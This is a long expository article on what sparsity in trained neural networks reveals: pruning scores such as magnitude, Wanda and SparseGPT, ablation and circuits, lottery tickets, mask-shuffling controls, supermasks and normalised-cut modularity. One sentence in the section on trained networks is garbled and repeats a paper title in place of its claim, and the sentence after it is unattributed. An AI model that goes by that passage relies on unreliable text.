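# What sparsity patterns in trained neural networks reveal about how they organise computation

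## Networks as graphs and the kinds of sparsity in them

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the network gives good answers. A network is sparse when most of the values of some kind inside it are zero. These values may be its weights, the outputs of its neurons on a given input, or the strengths of the links it makes between words in a text. A network is also called sparse when it needs only a few of its parts for a given task.

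Engineers want sparse networks because they can take less memory and computation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they compute it, want them because when most connections are missing, the ones that remain may show how the network divides its computation. Whether they do depends on which quantity is sparse and how it became sparse.

### The parts of a transformer

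A neuron takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that share the same inputs. Its weights form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input. Several layers in a row make a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

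Most current language models are transformers, which combine MLPs with a mechanism for moving information between words. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector then runs through the whole network, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel through which the network's components exchange information. In symbols, layer $\ell$ does the following:

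$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step but before the MLP step.

The attention step moves information between tokens, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, which determine how much information comes from each token, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's stream.

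The MLP step works on each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the stream $h$ onto a much larger set of neurons, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron individually, and $W_2$ maps the result back.

Before each of these steps, transformers usually apply LayerNorm or a close variant, which rescales the vector to a standard size. This can interfere with experiments that switch off part of the network, because the vector shrinks, LayerNorm divides it by a smaller number, and whatever remains becomes larger. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), a study of pruned image classifiers, limits this effect by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it would in the intact model.

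### From weights to a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. A neural network can be turned into a graph by making each neuron a node and each nonzero weight an edge between the two neurons it connects. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) does this for MLPs, using the absolute value of each weight as the strength of its edge. For image networks, whose layers slide small filters across a picture, the paper uses channels (the separate maps that a layer produces) as nodes, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the filter entries that link two channels.

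This weight graph omits biases and the signs of the weights, so two strong weights that cancel each other look like two strong connections. It also contains no information about the data, so an edge may be strong even though the neuron at one end never activates on any real input.

Drawing a transformer as a graph requires a further choice about what counts as a node or an edge, because the residual stream connects all the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which attention heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from one to any later one that its output can influence, even across many layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller nodes: single neurons, single attention channels, and single points at which a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.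 Each edge is one nonzero entry in a weight matrix. Edge counts from different studies can therefore measure quite different things.

### Pruning, ablation and circuits

Pruning means removing weights or whole units from a network, usually after training. A typical method scores each weight, for example by its absolute value, and sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The mask is the record of which weights or units were kept. Researchers often train the remaining weights a little further to recover lost accuracy.

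Ablation tests a unit's effect without changing the network's weights. A researcher replaces the unit's activation (its output on a given input) with a fixed value and checks how the network's answers change. The value can be zero (zero ablation) or the unit's average activation over a dataset (mean ablation). Mean ablation removes the unit's information about the current input while keeping its output in a normal range. Zero ablation is simpler, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that it can push a network into states it would not otherwise enter.

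A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that suffices to reproduce one behaviour. To check a candidate, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. Gao and colleagues trained a small model on Python code and found the circuit that determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in an early MLP layer detect the presence of a quotation mark and its type, and one attention head later copies the type to the end of the string.

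Arora and colleagues score circuits in two ways. Let $m$ be some measure of performance on the task. Their faithfulness score is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

so a circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1. They also ablate the circuit itself and keep the rest, in which case performance should collapse. Both scores compare outputs. Faithfulness in the fuller sense, the degree to which a circuit works in the way the full model does, is harder to establish.

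### Four kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most entries of a network's weight matrices are exactly zero, so most possible connections are absent. In a dense network, nearly all weights are nonzero. Activation sparsity means that most neurons output zero or nearly zero for a given input. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the set of inactive neurons changes from input to input. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, compared with 1 activation in 4.

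A network can have sparse activations without having sparse weights. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes how ordinary training leaves many neurons of a dense transformer inactive on any given input. Most current models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and these rarely output an exact zero, but many activations still have so little effect that the models are effectively sparse.

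Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in activity on a larger scale. In the design that *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes, many parallel MLPs, called experts, replace the single MLP of a layer. A small router scores the experts for each token and runs only those with the highest scores. In each of 23 layers, one recent model, documented in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), has 128 experts and runs 6 of them per token, plus one that always runs. It has 31.7 billion parameters (weights and biases), of which about 3.3 billion are active for any token. Yet almost none of its weights need to be zero, so Gao and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the experts have to stay in memory, including the idle ones.

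Attention sparsity means that a head puts nearly all its attention on a few earlier tokens. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so in a standard head this is a matter of degree. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) made the sparsity exact by adding an on-off gate to every link between two tokens. They then trained existing models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping prediction error close to its original level. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 0.22% of the links stayed open, and in the larger OLMo-7B, 0.44% did. The procedure closed links between tokens but did not set any of the model's weights to zero.

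Conversely, a model with sparse weights can have dense attention. One of the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, in which nearly all the weights are zero, tracks how deeply a list of brackets is nested. It does this with a head that spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole text and takes an average.

In the remaining kind of sparsity, a particular behaviour may depend on only a small circuit, with most of the network's units unnecessary for it. Even dense networks can have such circuits. Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense language model, on sentences that require a singular or a plural verb, and found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both of their tests.

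Weight sparsity does not guarantee small circuits either. Zhang pruned a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) until 70% or 90% of its weights were zero, then searched for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. In the dense model, a circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes on average. When all circuits had to match their own models equally well, those in the four main pruned models were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

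### A network that computes two functions

A small example shows why sparse wiring nevertheless looks so informative. Take a network with four inputs, four hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs. It should compute $y_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$ and $y_2 = |x_3 + x_4|$, two functions that have nothing to do with each other. The following weights do the job, with all biases at zero:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & \epsilon & \epsilon \\ -1 & 1 & \epsilon & \epsilon \\ \epsilon & \epsilon & 1 & 1 \\ \epsilon & \epsilon & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & \epsilon & \epsilon \\ \epsilon & \epsilon & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

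Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the kind of small leftover value that training tends to produce. All 24 possible connections are then present, so the graph is connected. For the input (3, 1, 2, 2), the correct answers are 2 and 4, and the network outputs about 2.08 and 4.06.

Pruning the twelve weights of size 0.01 makes the outputs exactly 2 and 4 and splits the graph into two halves with no edge between them. One half contains $x_1$, $x_2$, the first two hidden neurons and $y_1$, and the other contains the rest. Ablation confirms the division, since setting those two hidden neurons to zero also sets $y_1$ to zero but does not change $y_2$.

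Pruning made visible a division of labour that already existed. In the dense version, the same ablation cuts $y_1$ from 2.08 to 0.04 and changes $y_2$ by only 0.02. The activations are equally sparse in both versions, since two of the four hidden neurons are inactive on this input with or without the small weights.

A shuffle control helps test whether the two halves could be an accident of having few connections. It is a network with the same number of connections placed at random. In the example, there are 900,900 ways to place eight weights in the first matrix and four in the second, and only 36 of them give two separate halves of this shape. Real networks have too many possible arrangements to count, so researchers sample them. Filan and colleagues compared each trained MLP with 50 shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) adds a stricter control that keeps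 the zeros in place and shuffles only the surviving weights, which separates the effect of the connections' positions from the effect of their strengths.

Trained networks can behave like the example. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, as early as *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017)

In one reported case, a single network was trained on the merged data of three independent networks, and analysis separated it into three independent networks again. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained a network on four inputs and two unrelated formulas, $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$. They placed the neurons in an imaginary space and penalised every connection according to its strength and length. The network split into two parallel parts, one for each formula, with a somewhat higher error (0.0074 against 0.0058).

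### From zeros to parts to jobs

The example suggests a two-step inference, from a pattern of zeros to separate parts and from separate parts to separate jobs. Filan and colleagues tested a related hypothesis, that groups of neurons form because different parts of a network independently compute different things. The inference holds in the toy network because it was built that way, but it can fail at several points in a trained network.

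The zeros may be misleading. Pruning produces zeros in any network, and their positions depend on the scoring rule as well as on what the network learned. The positions also depend on the choice of axes. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons meaningful units. The residual stream has no such operation, and Barez and colleagues explain that one can rotate its axes without changing the computation. A matrix full of zeros may have hardly any after such a rotation.

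Zero weights may also fail to divide a network into modules. Liu and colleagues found that penalising only the size of weights, and not the length of connections, gave a fairly sparse network that was not modular. Conversely, sparse graphs are easier to split than dense ones even when the zeros fall at random, which is why the shuffle control matters. Two groups of neurons that look separate inside one MLP layer can also still exchange information through the residual stream.

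Separate parts of a network may not have separate jobs. Two disconnected groups of neurons could do the same work, or one task could need both. A network may also use superposition, which means representing more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature (a pattern of activity that corresponds to one concept) over several neurons. Each neuron then serves several unrelated features, so its connections do not belong to any single job. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, though common, could have other causes.

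Tests of whether parts of a network do separate jobs also have weaknesses. Ablation can trigger the LayerNorm effect, and a search for a small circuit can find one that gets the right answers by a rule the full model does not use. Zhang guarded against both problems and found that pruning made the vision transformer's weight graph more modular, but the circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much as before.

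## What a pruned network's surviving connections record

A mask depends on the scoring rule as well as the trained weights, so different rules can produce very different masks from the same network. Each mask is evidence only about what its rule measures. Researchers have also tested masks directly by moving the surviving connections to random positions and retraining the network. If it learns just as well, the exact positions did not matter.

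### How pruning methods rank weights

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It needs no data and assumes that a small weight has a small effect, which is reasonable when a neuron's inputs all have similar sizes.

Second-order methods estimate how much the loss (the error that training minimises) would rise without a given weight. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the loss changes by approximately

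$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the weights interact. Training ends near a point where the slopes are close to zero, so the change in loss from removing a weight depends mostly on the second derivatives. Removing weight $w_q$ and changing nothing else raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{qq}w_q^2$. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from the 1980s, uses this estimate. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the other weights to compensate, which changes the estimate to $w_q^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$.

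The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many for a language model. SparseGPT, a method from 2023, therefore works on one layer at a time and looks for the weights whose removal least disturbs that layer's output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, go a step further with a method they call Wanda. It scores the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$ as

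$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across a sample of text. SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of this one if we ignore correlations between inputs and drop a small stabilising constant.

The size of a weight's input matters in language models because, above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few dimensions of their internal vectors carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these dimensions can have a large effect. Wanda also compares each weight only with the others feeding the same neuron, and removes the same fraction of every neuron's input weights.

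Consider one neuron with four inputs:

| Weight | Input size | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning keeps the weights 0.8 and 0.5, while Wanda keeps 0.3 and 0.1. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, the mean square of the neuron's output is the sum of the squared Wanda scores, 1.77. The connections Wanda keeps account for 77% of it, and those magnitude pruning keeps account for the other 23%.

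The disagreement comes from a choice of scale. In a ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes. If we rescale the neurons so that all four inputs have a size of 1, the weights become 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and magnitude pruning keeps the same two connections as Wanda. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have completely different magnitude masks.

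Correlated inputs add another ambiguity. Suppose the input of size 10 is always exactly five times the input of size 2. Pruning can then remove the weight 0.3 without changing the output if the weight 0.1 rises to 0.16, or remove 0.1 if 0.3 rises to 0.8. A method that takes correlations into account would remove one of these two weights and then the original 0.8 weight, which leaves a third mask. The choice between the two duplicates is arbitrary. When a network contains redundancy, its mask shows only one of several adequate solutions, and a missing connection may have contributed to the output before pruning.

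The choice of pruning score also affects performance. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, and averaged its accuracy over seven tasks. Accuracy was 60.0% for the dense model, 46.9% after magnitude pruning, 54.2% after Wanda and 54.9% after SparseGPT. The differences were smaller in the 65-billion-parameter version, at 67.0% for the dense model, 62.7% after magnitude pruning and 66.7% after Wanda. Wanda does not adjust the surviving weights, so at least in the larger model, half of the trained weights can preserve nearly all of the measured accuracy without being changed, though a different half might also do so.

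### Learned masks and whole units

The scores so far apply to single weights. Structured pruning instead removes whole attention heads or MLP neurons. It is popular because ordinary hardware can exploit the smaller matrices, whereas scattered zeros often need special support. A mask over single weights shows which connections remain, but a mask over units only shows which units the network can do without. The weights inside the surviving units can all be nonzero.

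Structured pruning can use scores too, but a more direct approach is to learn the mask. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, attach an adjustable gate $m_k$ to each head and each MLP neuron, so that a layer's output becomes

$$y = \sum_k m_k f_k(X)$$

where $f_k(X)$ is the contribution of unit $k$. A gate of zero removes the unit. With all the model's weights frozen, training adjusts the gates to minimise

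$$L_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nonzero gates})$$

The number of nonzero gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. A common remedy is a smooth substitute. Huang and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to convert each gate's parameter into a score between 0 and 1, and penalise the model when the average score departs from the fraction of units they want to keep. During training they make the curve steeper until it is almost a step. A second penalty discourages intermediate scores. A 7-billion-parameter model has only about 350,000 gates, and learning them takes about 40 minutes.

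A learned mask can account for interactions that individual scores don't capture. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone does little harm, so a method that scores them separately may discard both. Training the mask's gates together can remove one head and keep the other.

Learned gates can take values other than 0 and 1. Most surviving gates end up near 1, but some are much smaller and others are larger, so the procedure also rescales the units it keeps. On LLaMA-7B with 20% of units removed, allowing this wider range of values raised average accuracy from 61.7% to 63.9%. Some of the pruned model's performance therefore comes from rescaling, and good performance alone does not show that the surviving units were the important ones in the original model.

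The mask also depends on the text used to learn it. When Huang and colleagues replaced their general educational web text with instructions, accuracy fell by 0.53 percentage points in LLaMA-7B and 0.87 in a mixture-of-experts model. If a unit matters only for material missing from the text used to learn the mask, nothing in the learning process prevents its removal.

*Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (Wang, 2026) defines redundancy differently again. It builds two co-activation graphs, which link neurons with similar activity whether or not a weight joins them. One graph uses each neuron's value before the nonlinear function, and the other uses its value afterwards. Each neuron is scored by how much it contributes to the main differences between the graphs, and low-scoring neurons are considered redundant. In a small digit classifier, ablating groups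 of high-scoring neurons reduced accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than ablating low-scoring groups. The score is therefore related to how much neurons contribute to accuracy, but this test did not compare it with simpler scores such as magnitude.

### Where the surviving units are in language models

A pruning method can leave some layers denser than others only if its budget allows it. Wanda removes the same fraction of weights from every row of every layer it prunes, so those layers end up equally dense whatever the model. Huang and colleagues mostly used a global budget, which lets the method remove many units from one layer and few from another.

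In LLaMA-7B at 20% sparsity, most attention heads survived, and the removed heads were concentrated in a few layers. At 50% sparsity the pattern was much more selective. Some of this was inevitable because half of the heads had to be removed, but the budget did not determine which layers would lose them. The fraction of heads removed varied more between layers than the fraction of MLP neurons removed, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that attention is more redundant.

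The share of MLP neurons that the method removed was roughly U-shaped across layers. It was relatively large in the first layers, smaller in the early-to-middle layers, and then rose towards the end, with a slight drop in the last few layers. This fits an existing conjecture that later layers contribute less to a model's output.

When Huang and colleagues required every layer of LLaMA-7B to lose the same 20% of its units, average accuracy was only 0.48 percentage points lower than when the method could remove different shares from different layers. Pruning with that freedom had itself lowered accuracy by 1.83 points. The uneven pattern therefore gives only a small advantage at this sparsity. It could matter more at 50%, where the method has to remove more important units.

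How pruning is distributed matters more in mixture-of-experts models. Huang and colleagues pruned neurons inside the experts of DeepSeekMoE-16B, but not its attention heads. Even at 20% sparsity, most of the removed neurons came from experts that the router seldom chose. At 40% and 60%, a core of frequently used experts survived while the rest shrank further. Compared with pruning that had no constraint on where neurons were removed, accuracy was 1.09 percentage points lower when every layer had to lose an equal share of its neurons, and 1.97 points lower when every expert had to.

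The mask may close an expert's gates simply because the expert handles few tokens and so has little influence on the average loss. The mask would then largely reproduce the router's usage statistics. It would not show that rarely used experts are useless, because an expert in a rare language would look expendable if the text were mostly English.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that three pruning methods all kept a smaller fraction of the weights in the deeper layers of two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. The agreement between methods is a reason to take the pattern more seriously. But deeper layers in these networks usually contain many more weights, so a lower fraction can still mean more surviving connections.

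A pattern like this can appear without training. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) applied magnitude pruning to networks with random starting weights, and it removed different fractions of the weights from different layers. This happened because the standard method for choosing starting weights gives each layer a spread that depends on its number of connections. When every layer had the same spread, magnitude pruning removed about the same fraction from each. A layer-wise pattern in a trained network therefore needs to be compared with the pattern that the same pruning method produces before training.

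### Lottery tickets

The fraction of weights that survive in each layer is a coarse pattern. The lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin in 2019, drew attention to whether the exact positions of the surviving weights matter. At the time, researchers generally believed that networks needed far more weights to learn a task than to perform it. The hypothesis states that a sufficiently large random network contains a sparse subnetwork that can reach about the same accuracy as the full network when trained on its own. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

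Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, summarise the procedure for finding one:

1. Train the dense network from random starting weights.
2. Remove a small percentage of the weights, choosing those with the smallest absolute values.
3. Return the remaining weights to their starting values.
4. Train again, and repeat the cycle until the network is sparse enough.

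If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave about 11% of the original weights. The result combines a mask, which contains information from after training, with a set of starting values from before it.

In deeper networks, this procedure fails to find winning tickets unless step 3 returns the weights to their values slightly after the start of training. This version, called lottery ticket rewinding, takes a lot of computation. In one comparison by Arora and Teuscher, it needed the equivalent of 3,058 passes through the training data to obtain and train a small image classifier with 1.44% of its weights remaining, while methods that prune before training needed about 160.

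Frankle and Carbin also found that a ticket reached lower accuracy after training when they kept its mask but drew new random starting weights. This suggested that the mask worked best with its original starting weights, and it encouraged attempts to find good masks without training the dense network first.

### Shuffling the mask

Frankle and colleagues tested four ways of choosing a mask before training. Magnitude pruning at initialisation keeps the largest random weights. SNIP scores each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, a first-order estimate of its effect on the loss. GraSP is designed to preserve the strength of the gradients after pruning. SynFlow scores each weight by the total strength of the paths that run through it.

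They then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of connections but at random positions. After training, the shuffled networks were as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. Drawing new starting values for the weights made no difference either. In effect, these methods choose only how many weights to remove from each layer, because their choice of individual weights doesn't improve accuracy. GraSP's accuracy stayed the same even when they reversed its ranking and kept exactly the weights it was supposed to remove.

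Shuffling also exposed an artefact of how SynFlow prunes. In VGG-16, an image classifier, SynFlow removed all the connections of 52% of the neurons, while SNIP did this to 11% and magnitude pruning to none. Once SynFlow removes a few connections from a neuron, fewer paths run through it, so its other connections score lower and SynFlow tends to remove them next. The disconnected neurons therefore don't show that the task needed only half of the network's neurons. After shuffling, almost all the neurons had connections again.

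Su and colleagues independently went further. They gave SNIP, GraSP and the original lottery ticket procedure meaningless data during pruning, with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting networks on the real images. Accuracy did not fall. Shuffling the masks within layers did not lower it either. Finally, they placed connections at random without computing scores, using a simple formula that keeps a smaller fraction in deeper layers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a ResNet-32 with 95% of its weights removed this way reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the original ticket procedure, 91.2% for SNIP and 91.8% for GraSP.

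Singh and Liu (2021) propose one explanation in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*. They found that shuffling barely changed the distribution of surviving weight values in each layer, which is consistent with the insensitivity but does not establish its cause. One would also expect the insensitivity because, before training, the neurons in a layer are random draws and have not learned distinct roles for a mask to follow.

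When Frankle and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to a trained network, shuffling the mask did reduce accuracy. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, random pruning could remove 20% of the weights without loss of accuracy, SNIP and SynFlow at initialisation 59%, and magnitude pruning after training 93.1%. Good layer proportions therefore account for part of the benefit of pruning, but choosing specific weights after training allows many more to be removed.

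The timing experiment supports this reading. Frankle and colleagues trained networks for a while, pruned them, then trained them again in full. The later they pruned, the better magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow performed, and the more shuffling reduced their accuracy. Random pruning gave the same accuracy whenever it was done, so the extra training time alone does not explain the improvement.

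A useful set of connections seems to exist some time before it can be identified from the weights. In a ResNet-20, a mask found after training worked well when applied to the weights from step 1,000. Magnitude pruning that used only the information available at a given step did not reach the same accuracy until step 25,000.

Arora and Teuscher found that better search can make this point come earlier. Their method, Concrete Ticket Search, gives each weight a probability of survival and adjusts all the probabilities together, with the weights fixed, to make the sparse network's outputs nearly match the dense network's. With 1.44% of the weights in a ResNet-20, it reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.9% for lottery ticket rewinding and 67.7% for SNIP. They report that its masks pass the shuffle and reinitialisation tests, meaning that both changes lower accuracy, and attribute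 the weakness of earlier methods to scoring weights individually. The comparison is not entirely even, because their search starts after about seven and a half passes through the data. However, they also list Gem-Miner, which learns masks on untrained networks, as passing the tests, with 77.9% accuracy.

The results so far are as follows:

| How the mask was chosen | Effect of shuffling within layers | Source |
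|---|---|---|
| SNIP and GraSP, before training | No loss | Frankle and colleagues; Su and colleagues |
| SynFlow and magnitude, before training | No loss, sometimes a gain | Frankle and colleagues |
| Lottery ticket with weights from the very start | No loss in ResNet-32 and VGG-19 | Su and colleagues |
| Magnitude, after training | Lower accuracy | Frankle and colleagues |
| Lottery ticket rewinding | Lower accuracy | Arora and Teuscher |
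| Concrete Ticket Search and Gem-Miner | Lower accuracy | Arora and Teuscher |

The original lottery ticket is harder to explain, because its mask comes from a trained network and yet shuffling the mask does no harm. This is probably because the test measures how well a mask works with a particular set of weights. In networks of this size, the weights from the very start of training may be too far from the trained solution for its mask to help. Su and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, which found that shuffling tickets did harm, had used weights from slightly later in training.

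They also examined networks that keep their fully trained weights after pruning and then train further. For these they used a weaker test, shuffling the values of the surviving weights but leaving the mask in place. In the 95% sparse ResNet-32, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3%, about the level of a random mask with sensible layer proportions. This shows that the pairing of values and positions matters, but gives little reason to think that the positions alone provide much of the benefit.

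Even where shuffling the mask does hurt, the test doesn't show what kind of structure was lost. Shuffling within a layer changes which neurons are connected, but it also evens out the number of connections per neuron. A mask might work well simply because it gives more connections to the neurons that receive useful input. Separating these explanations requires a stricter control that preserves each neuron's number of connections. This matters for later claims about modularity in pruned networks, because the same shuffle can remove both a network's groups and its well-connected neurons.

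### Masks on untrained weights

In the lottery ticket and shuffling experiments, researchers trained the weights after choosing the mask. In 2019 Hattie Zhou and colleagues instead searched for masks that let a network perform a task while its weights stay at their random values. They called these masks supermasks.

Edge-popup, a 2020 method by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues, gives every connection a score. On each training step, the network uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. Each connection is either used or left out, so the method calculates gradients as if that choice were continuous and uses them to raise or lower the scores.

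A single neuron shows why this can work. Suppose its four random weights are 0.9, −1.1, 1.0 and −0.8. A mask that keeps only 0.9 and 1.0 makes the neuron compute roughly the sum of two inputs. The opposite mask makes it compute roughly minus the sum of the other two. A large random network has an enormous number of possible masks, and searching through them is a form of training in which each weight is either kept or removed.

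A supermask therefore encodes a learned solution only in combination with its random weights. If we draw new weights for the neuron above, the same mask will probably compute something else. The positions of the surviving connections show which random initial weights were useful, so similar tasks could produce quite different masks. Mask search is also flexible enough to create a new behaviour as well as find an existing one, which is a reason to be cautious about circuits found with learned masks.

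Supermasks perform a task well immediately, but Arora and Teuscher note that the subnetworks found by edge-popup do not improve with further training. The method also fails when very few connections remain. A ResNet-20 pruned to 1.44% density had 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing among ten classes.

### What a ticket's mask encodes

Like a supermask, a lottery ticket's mask fails with new starting weights, even though it comes from trained weights. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) investigated whether it fails only because the neurons are in a different order.

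The order of neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. In the earlier example of a network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ and $|x_3 + x_4|$, hidden neurons 1 and 2 handled the first function and neurons 3 and 4 handled the second. Another training run could just as easily reverse this assignment. The first network's mask would then remove exactly the connections that the second network relies on, even though both networks have the same structure.

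To correct for this, Adnan and colleagues trained two dense networks, A and B, from different random weights. They matched each neuron in A with a neuron in B, choosing the pairing that made the activations as similar as possible over the training data. They pruned A to obtain a mask and reordered it according to the pairing. If $\pi_\ell$ is the reordering for layer $\ell$, the new mask is

$$M'_\ell = \pi_\ell M_\ell \pi_{\ell-1}^\top$$

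Finally, they took B back to an early point in its training and trained it again with the reordered mask.

The experiments covered ResNet-20 networks of several widths at sparsities from 80% to 97%, as well as VGG-11 and, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, ResNet-50. The reordered mask gave better results than the original mask, and the advantage grew with sparsity. Matching also worked better in wider networks. So at least part of what a ticket's mask encodes does not depend on the particular starting weights, once the neurons have corresponding labels.

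This result is encouraging for graph analysis. Reordering neurons moves the entries of a weight matrix but doesn't change the shape of the weight graph, so the graph is more natural to compare between networks than the mask. However, the experiment doesn't show which property of the graph is responsible for the result, because the reordered mask preserves groups, paths and the number of connections per neuron together.

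Earlier work had found that training the original ticket with its own weights largely recovers the solution from which the ticket came. Adnan and colleagues add that the ticket's solution and the dense network's solution lie in the same low-error region. Moving the weights in a straight line from one solution to the other does not raise the error much, after correcting for a shrinkage of activations along the way. Networks trained with the reordered mask from new starting weights differed from each other much more in their predictions than networks trained from the original ticket did, so the same pattern of connections can support a variety of solutions.

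The reordering takes a lot of computation because it requires training the second network in full before pruning can begin. It also does not remove the need for some early training. In ResNet-20, neither the original ticket nor the reordered mask performed well with weights from the start of training. Both improved with weights from later in training, until the gains levelled off.

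## Groups of densely connected neurons in the weight graph

The shuffling experiments showed that the positions of surviving connections can matter, but not which property of the positions matters. It may be that the neurons form groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Structural modularity is the degree to which a weight graph divides into such groups. Measuring it requires a formula that scores a proposed division of the neurons and a method for finding a division that scores well.

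### The normalised cut

Suppose we divide the neurons into $k$ groups, $C_1$ to $C_k$. Let $\text{cut}(C_i)$ be the total weight of the edges that leave group $i$, and let its volume, $\text{vol}(C_i)$, be the total edge weight attached to its neurons. An edge inside the group counts twice in the volume, once for each end. The normalised cut is

$$\text{Ncut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{cut}(C_i)}{\text{vol}(C_i)}$$

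Each fraction lies between 0, when no edge leaves the group, and 1, when every edge does. A lower total means a more modular graph. Filan and colleagues, who applied this measure to trained networks, call a graph clusterable if its normalised cut is low.

Take a single layer with inputs 1 and 3 and outputs 2 and 4. The edge between 1 and 2 has weight 4, the edge between 2 and 3 has weight 1, and the edge between 3 and 4 has weight 4. Only the edge of weight 1 leaves the group {1, 2}. The volume of the group is 9, because neuron 1 has edges of total weight 4 and neuron 2 has edges of total weight 5. Some possible divisions score as follows:

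| Division | Normalised cut |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1/9 + 1/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| {1} and {2, 3, 4} | 4/4 + 4/14 ≈ 1.29 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 8/8 + 8/10 = 1.8 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 9/9 + 9/9 = 2 |

The worst division puts the inputs in one group and the outputs in the other. Neurons in the same layer of an MLP have no edges between them, so a group has to span layers to contribute less than the maximum of 1 to the total.

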